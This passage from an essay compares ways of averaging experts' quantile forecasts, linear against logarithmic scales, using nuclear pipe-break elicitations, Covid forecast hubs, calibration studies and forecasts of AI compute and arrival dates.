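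A defender of the expected value can answer that the expert with the highest estimate matters most because that estimate accounts for most of the expected harm. If the analysts doubt an expert, they can lower that person's weight, which is more direct than changing the scale for everyone. Experience can also correct the weights. In the invented example, 2,000 reactor-years without a break would cut the alarmed expert's weight from 50% to 12% and the pooled frequency by about three quarters. For breaks as rare as one in a million years, though, this correction would take longer than a human lifetime.

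The mean also depends on the part of each distribution above the 95% quantile, the highest point the panelists were asked to estimate. Some panelists put that quantile as much as 1,000 times above their median. A full lognormal curve with that spread has a mean 6,747 times its median, and 98% of the distribution lies below the mean. The NRC analysts cut off the top 0.1% of each curve to keep such tails from dominating the mean, but the means from the most credible curve shapes could still differ by up to a factor of six. For the largest breaks in pressurised-water reactors, Panelist C's medians were in line with everyone else's, but C's wide bounds produced a much higher mean. An expert can therefore dominate the pooled mean just by reporting great uncertainty, and the size of the effect depends on the curve the analyst chooses.

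Another reply is that the goal may be a central view. Someone describing what a panel thinks has no reason to let one member's answer represent everyone's, and the NRC set out to find something like a consensus. Brothers argues that excessive caution also has a cost, since money spent guarding against an outlier's fear could be better spent elsewhere. That is true if the outlier is mistaken, but the analysts don't know that when they pool the estimates. Engineers also use these frequencies in risk assessments, which multiply them by the chance that later safeguards fail. A central view is a poor input to that calculation unless the user remembers that it is not the expected frequency.

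The expected-value argument favours the probability average over the arithmetic mean of quantiles. Both methods give the same mean, but for 7-inch breaks the arithmetic mean of quantiles gives a median 37 times higher, which the argument does not support.

### Rates and waiting times

The arithmetic mean of frequencies looks cautious because the highest frequency dominates it. If the same experts had given the expected number of years until a break, the longest time, which corresponds to the lowest frequency, would have dominated the arithmetic mean.

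Brothers illustrates the effect of outliers with six made-up frequencies. Five are close to one in a million per year, and the sixth is 100 times higher or 100 times lower. The last column below adds the result of averaging the corresponding waiting times and converting back to a frequency.

| Sixth estimate | Averaging frequencies | Geometric mean | Averaging waiting times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 times higher | 1.8 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ |
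| 100 times lower | 8.8 × 10⁻⁷ | 4.8 × 10⁻⁷ | 5.7 × 10⁻⁸ |

When one expert gives a much higher frequency than the others, averaging frequencies multiplies the group's estimated frequency by about 17, while averaging waiting times hardly changes it. When one expert gives a much lower frequency, averaging waiting times divides the estimate by about 18, while averaging frequencies hardly changes it. The geometric mean moves by a factor of about two in either case, and it is the same whether the experts give frequencies or waiting times. With a linear average, one extreme expert can largely determine the result, and asking for frequencies or waiting times determines whether high or low estimates have more influence.

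The expected-value argument can't settle the choice alone, because it supports both averages for different purposes. Yearly harm is proportional to the frequency, so its expected value requires averaging frequencies, whereas a plant's total income before its first break is proportional to the waiting time and requires averaging waits. For the invented owner with two experts, the chance of a break next year is 1 in 1,980, yet the expected wait is 50,500 years. Both figures are correct because they come from the same probability average, although no single constant rate could produce both.

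Forecasts of a one-time event such as the arrival of transformative AI raise the same problem. Take the two invented forecasters from earlier, with constant hazard rates of 10% and 1% per year, and suppose a government needs ten years to prepare. The forecasters give chances of 63% and 10% that AI arrives before the government is ready. If each is equally likely to be right, the chance is 36%. Averaging the hazard rates gives 42%, and averaging the waiting times gives 17%. The geometric mean gives 27%, so in this case averaging on a logarithmic scale also gives too low a chance.

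## Testing a scale against outcomes

An analyst could test which scale gives more accurate averages by taking many past questions with known answers, averaging the forecasters' quantiles on both the linear and the logarithmic scale, and scoring each average against what happened. But some scores depend on the scale used to measure errors, so the choice of score can determine which average does better.

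### Scores and their scales

The logarithmic score and the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) are both proper, meaning that forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they believe. A forecast with density f gets a logarithmic score of ln f(y) when the outcome is y, and higher is better. The CRPS measures the gap between the forecast's CDF and a perfect one, which jumps from 0 to 1 at the outcome, so lower is better.

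The logarithmic score ranks forecasters the same way on every scale. Relabelling the axis with an increasing function g divides every density by g′(x), so the score becomes

ln f(y) − ln g′(y)

The last term depends on the axis and the outcome but not on the forecast. Changing the axis therefore shifts every forecaster's score on a question by the same amount, so it can't change their ranking on one question or on an average over many.

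In the first compute example, the equally certain forecasters A and B have a pooled median of 10³¹ FLOP on the logarithmic scale and 5 × 10³³ on the linear scale. If the requirement turns out to be 10³² FLOP, the logarithmic pool scores −1.57 and the linear pool −1.96 when density is measured per order of magnitude. Measuring density per FLOP changes the scores to −76.1 and −76.5. The logarithmic pool scores 0.39 higher in both cases.

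The CRPS behaves differently. On the linear scale it is

∫ [F(x) − 1(x ≥ y)]² dx

where 1(x ≥ y) is 1 for values at or above the outcome and 0 below it. On a logarithmic axis, u = ln x, and a small step du equals dx/x, so the score becomes

∫ [F(x) − 1(x ≥ y)]² dx/x

Both formulas use the same squared gap at each value but weight it differently. On the linear scale, a gap over the range from 10³³ to 10³⁴ FLOP counts 100,000 times as much as an equal gap over the range from 10²⁸ to 10²⁹, while on the logarithmic scale the two count equally.

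On a single question, the linear CRPS penalises overestimates more than underestimates by the same factor. A forecast ten times too high misses by nine times the outcome, while one ten times too low misses by 0.9 times the outcome. In the example above, the logarithmic pool's CRPS is better than the linear pool's by a factor of 1.7 on the logarithmic scale and about 360 on the linear scale.

Across several questions, the linear CRPS also gives most weight to those with the largest values, which can reverse the ranking. In the next example, two invented forecasters are each certain of a single value, so the CRPS is the distance between the forecast and the outcome.

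| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts (invented) | 10 and 1,000 | 10,000 and 1,000,000 | |
| Outcome (invented) | 100 | 400,000 | |
| Linear pool | 505 | 505,000 | |
| Logarithmic pool | 100 | 100,000 | |
| Linear pool's error, original units | 405 | 105,000 | 52,700 |
| Logarithmic pool's error, original units | 0 | 300,000 | 150,000 |
| Linear pool's error, orders of magnitude | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
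| Logarithmic pool's error, orders of magnitude | 0 | 0.60 | 0.30 |

The linear pool scores better in the original units because it did better on the question with the large answer, but the logarithmic pool scores better in orders of magnitude. An analyst who compares the two pools with the CRPS on one scale has therefore partly determined the result by choosing that scale.

### Epidemic forecasts scored on both scales

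Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2023), in *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales*, measured how much the scoring scale matters for real forecasts. They used forecasts of weekly Covid cases and deaths in 32 countries, made between March 2021 and December 2022 and collected by the European COVID-19 Forecast Hub. Seven models had forecast both quantities often enough to compare. Each forecast was for one to four weeks ahead and consisted of 23 quantiles, so Bosse and colleagues used an approximation of the CRPS that is computed from quantiles. They scored every forecast as submitted, and again after replacing each count x with ln(x + 1).

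The main argument for measuring errors in epidemic forecasts on a log scale is that epidemics grow exponentially. If a forecaster starts from the right count but gets the average growth rate wrong by ε in either direction, the logarithm of the forecast is off by εt after t weeks. In plain counts, overstating the growth rate by ε produces a larger error than understating it by ε. The same reasoning applies to forecasts of training compute.

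The two scales mostly ranked the models in the same order on a single forecast, but the rankings changed considerably once Bosse and colleagues averaged over many forecasts. In plain counts, a tenfold larger epidemic produced scores about seven times as large, so the biggest countries and the peaks dominated the averages. On the log scale, scores hardly depended on the size of the epidemic. The log scale also penalized models less for predicting continued growth after a peak and more for missing an upswing from low numbers. One model that tended to overpredict cases moved up the ranking. The hub's simple baseline model moved down because it often put probability on zero cases, which makes a forecast extremely wide in relative terms. The hub's pooled forecast ranked first on both scales.

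The 1 in ln(x + 1) also affects the result. When Bosse and colleagues replaced it with 0.001, the smallest countries got the most weight in the scores. With a number much larger than typical counts, countries got almost the same weights as on the linear scale.

They also found that an analyst has to take logarithms before scoring, because taking the logarithm of the finished CRPS makes the score improper. In their simulation, the true distribution had a width of 1 on the logarithmic scale, but a forecaster got the best expected score by reporting a width of 0.9, which is overconfident.

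The logarithmic score would avoid the question of scale, as Bosse and colleagues acknowledge. But a single badly wrong forecast can greatly worsen a forecaster's average under that score, and it is hard to apply to forecasts that consist only of quantiles. Bosse and colleagues recommend reporting results on more than one scale. Their study is evidence that the scoring scale can change which model scores best, but it does not compare pooling rules, so it leaves open which scale is better for averaging quantiles.

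### Calibration in 49 studies of expert judgement

A calibration test also avoids the need to choose a scoring scale. Experts give 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles for questions from their own field whose answers the analyst knows or will soon learn. If a pool is well calibrated, about 5% of the answers fall below its 5% quantile, 45% between that and the median, 45% between the median and the 95% quantile, and 5% above. The test calculates how likely a well-calibrated pool would be to show a mismatch at least as large as the observed one. Replotting the answers and the pool's quantiles on a different scale doesn't change how many answers fall in each band.

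*Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence* (Cooke, 2022) applies this test to 49 studies carried out since 2006, in which 530 experts answered 580 such questions. The table compares quantile averaging with two kinds of probability averaging, one that weights the experts equally and one that gives more weight to those who did well on the test questions.

| Pool | Studies failing at the 5% level | Studies failing at the 0.1% level | Average informativeness |
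|---|---|---|---|
| Quantile average | 28 | 15 | 1.03 |
| Probability average, equal weights | 2 | 1 | 0.49 |
| Probability average, performance weights | 3 | 1 | 1.01 |

A perfectly calibrated combined forecast would fail a 5% test in two or three of 49 studies by chance, so both probability averages were about as well calibrated as this test could show. The quantile average failed in more than half of the studies. Informativeness measures how concentrated a forecast is, and doubling it roughly halves the width of the 90% interval. The quantile average's intervals were therefore about half as wide as those of the equally weighted probability average, but in most studies they were too narrow.

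Cooke's formula takes the mean of the experts' values, which is the linear scale, and the article does not describe any separate treatment for questions whose answers span orders of magnitude. The 28 failures are therefore evidence against linear quantile averaging as Cooke defines it. They do not show how the logarithmic scale would have done on the same questions. (Sternberg's simulations of reaction times, in which quantile averaging also did badly, have the same limitation.)

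Some of the failures would probably have happened on a logarithmic scale too. Suppose one expert's 90% interval runs from 1 to 2 and another's from 100 to 200. Averaging the endpoints gives 50.5 to 101 on a linear scale and 10 to 20 on a logarithmic one. The logarithmic interval lies outside both experts' intervals, and the linear one overlaps the second only from 100 to 101. If either expert is right, both averaged intervals are likely to miss the true value. Changing the scale moves the averaged interval but doesn't make it wide enough to cover both experts' ranges.

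The forecast errors in the same studies are more relevant to the choice of scale. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) compared the average of the experts' medians with the median of their averaged probability distributions. One question asked how many of 11,277 raw ground beef samples had tested positive for salmonella. The answer was 200, and the median of the averaged distributions was close to that, while the average of 48 experts' medians was 533. Across 570 predictions, the averaged medians were typically 46% further from the truth.

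Cooke and colleagues also expressed each error as a multiple of the true value. The mean error was 3.8 for the median of the probability average and 1,472 for the average of medians. An underestimate of a positive quantity can't be off by more than the true value, so a mean error of 1,472 must come from enormous overestimates. Averaging the medians on a logarithmic scale would have reduced those overestimates.

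That is evidence against averaging medians on the linear scale when one expert's median may be far too high, but it is weaker than it looks from the figure of 1,472. The geometric means of the errors are 0.63 and 0.43, so the typical gap is modest, and a few questions account for most of the difference. Dividing an error by the outcome also penalises overestimates more than underestimates, and Bosse and colleagues warn that scaling forecasts by the outcome can make a score improper.

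The United States counterpart of the European hub faced similar outliers. It avoided the choice of scale in July 2020 by switching from the mean of the teams' quantiles at each probability level to the median. *Comparing trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths* (Ray, Brooks and colleagues, 2022) describes the change. Software errors or faulty data sometimes distorted teams' forecasts, and in one example two teams' forecasts of deaths in Ohio differed by orders of magnitude. Ray and colleagues concluded from two years of forecasts that the equally weighted median was a good choice in those conditions. They compared it with the mean on the linear scale, so their results do not show whether a geometric mean would have handled the outliers well enough.

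### Letting past data choose the transformation

With enough past outcomes, an analyst can estimate a transformation instead of choosing one. Garratt, Henckel and Vahey (2022), in *Empirically-transformed Linear Opinion Pools*, do this for forecasts that they have already pooled by averaging probabilities:

1. Combine all the past pooled forecasts into one distribution, with CDF φ.
2. Find the position of each value x of the new pooled forecast in that distribution, φ(x), which lies between 0 and 1.
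3. Fit a CDF, F, to the past outcomes.
4. Replace x with the past outcome at the same position, F⁻¹(φ(x)).

The method narrows the pool if past pools have been too wide, and adds skew if outcomes have been skewed while the forecasts were symmetric. Garratt and colleagues tested it on forecasts of US inflation from 28 simple models for the 122 quarters from 1990 to mid-2020, using only data available at the time of each forecast. Compared with the untransformed probability average, it lowered the CRPS by 14% for forecasts one quarter ahead and by 33% for forecasts four quarters ahead. It also did better than the beta-transformed pool of Gneiting and Ranjan.

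The transformation is applied after pooling, so these gains are not evidence for a particular scale when averaging quantiles. To test the scale more directly, an analyst could estimate the exponent α in g(x) = x^α. They would pool past forecasts at several values of α from 0 (the geometric mean) to 1 (the arithmetic mean) and keep the value with the best logarithmic score. They would then check that value on questions left out of the estimate, in case it fit the others only by luck.

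Garratt and colleagues' method also assumes that the quantity's distribution stays roughly the same over time. That may be true of inflation, but training compute grows too fast for past levels to be a good guide to future ones. An analyst could apply the method to yearly growth rates instead. The method can't be used for the arrival date of transformative AI, because there are no past outcomes to fit.

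### Resolved forecasts about AI

Sarma and colleagues argue that forecasters of AI should be scored on intermediate questions that resolve within six to 24 months. Some sets of resolved questions already exist. Open Philanthropy (2023) analysed 111 AI questions that it had commissioned from the forecasting platform Metaculus, 69 of which had clear answers by June 2023. It scored Metaculus's own pooled forecast, so the analysis does not compare ways of pooling.

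Forecasters in the 2022 tournament predicted compute directly. Hadshar found in 2023 that the superforecasters' medians for 2024 were already too low for FLOP per dollar and for the cost of the largest training run. Epoch AI's estimate for the best available chip was then about 4.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar, six times the forecast. The cost of the largest run had also passed the forecast of $35 million, and at the measured growth rate of 3.5-fold a year it would have passed $120 million in 2024, over three times the forecast. Cotra's 2022 figure for 2025, 3.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar, was much closer but also too low.

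Pooling the superforecasters' figure with Cotra's shows that such a question gives little evidence about which scale is better. The comparison is rough because the two figures are for different years and the outcome is from 2023.

| Quantity averaged | Pooled FLOP per dollar | How far below the 2023 estimate |
|---|---|---|
| FLOP per dollar | 2.3 × 10¹⁸ | 1.9 times |
| Logarithm of FLOP per dollar | 1.6 × 10¹⁸ | 2.6 times |
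| Dollars per FLOP | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ | 3.6 times |

Averaging on the linear scale gives the best result in the table if the forecasters state FLOP per dollar, and the worst if they state dollars per FLOP. The tournament asked for a price in dollars. Both forecasts of FLOP per dollar were too low, so the rule that gave the highest number did best, and the result reflects the forecasters' shared bias. The definition of price matters as much as the pooling rule, since the tournament asked for the retail price of a chip and Cotra assumed that large companies pay two to three times less.

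Forecasters have often underestimated AI in this way. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of 172 tournament questions that had resolved. On four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and domain experts 24.6%. One of the four was a date, the year in which AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AI reached that level in July 2025, an outcome to which superforecasters had given 2.3% and experts 8.6%.

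When forecast dates are all too late, averaging waiting times on the logarithmic scale will look better, because it never gives a later date than the linear scale. When forecasts of compute are all too low, the linear scale will look better, because it never gives a lower number. The same underestimate of AI progress can therefore favour either scale, depending on whether the question is about dates or compute. A fair test needs questions where forecasters overestimated progress as well as questions where they underestimated it. The tournament includes some overestimates, though not about AI. Superforecasters' median forecast for the carbon dioxide that machines would capture from the air in 2024 was 0.32 million tonnes and experts' was 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. The two forecasts average 0.46 million on the linear scale and 0.44 million on the logarithmic scale,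 both more than 40 times too high.

That example also shows why questions on which forecasters nearly agree are of little use. Suppose the linear and logarithmic pools are lognormal with the same standard deviation σ, in orders of magnitude, and their medians are d orders of magnitude apart. If one pool is correct, its expected advantage in logarithmic score is d²/(2σ²) per question, with a standard deviation of d/σ. For its total advantage to be twice the standard deviation, the number of questions must be

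n = 16σ²/d²

If two forecasters differ by a factor of 100, the pools are 0.7 orders of magnitude apart, and with σ = 1 the analyst needs about 32 questions. If the forecasters differ by a factor of two and σ is 0.3, the analyst needs about 2,200. These figures assume independent questions, but questions about AI compute in the same few years are far from independent, because one investment boom moves all the answers together.

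In the tournament, the median of the participants' forecasts was more accurate than a typical individual's forecast by about one standard deviation, but it did not beat a simple extrapolation of trends. This result does not show which scale is better, because the median is the same on both. The Forecasting Research Institute also found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on short-term questions and their views on long-term risks. A scale that did well on questions a year or two ahead might therefore do poorly on questions decades ahead, and Sarma and colleagues call scoring over such horizons an open problem.

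Nobody can score an arrival date for transformative AI, because it has not arrived. An analyst can score the years that have passed without it, but such a score can only favour the linear scale, whose dates are never earlier. For the two invented forecasters with constant hazard rates, the pooled mean wait is 55 years on the linear scale and 31.6 years on the logarithmic scale. The probability of five years passing without the event is 91% under the linear pool and 85% under the logarithmic pool, so the linear pool scores better if that happens. If the event then happened in the sixth year, the logarithmic pool would score better, because its probability density is higher for that year, as it is throughout the first 41 years.

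The tournament's next questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters put the probability at 1% and experts at 9%. Another is the date of the first publicly known advanced AI system. Each question will have a single outcome, as will the arrival of transformative AI.
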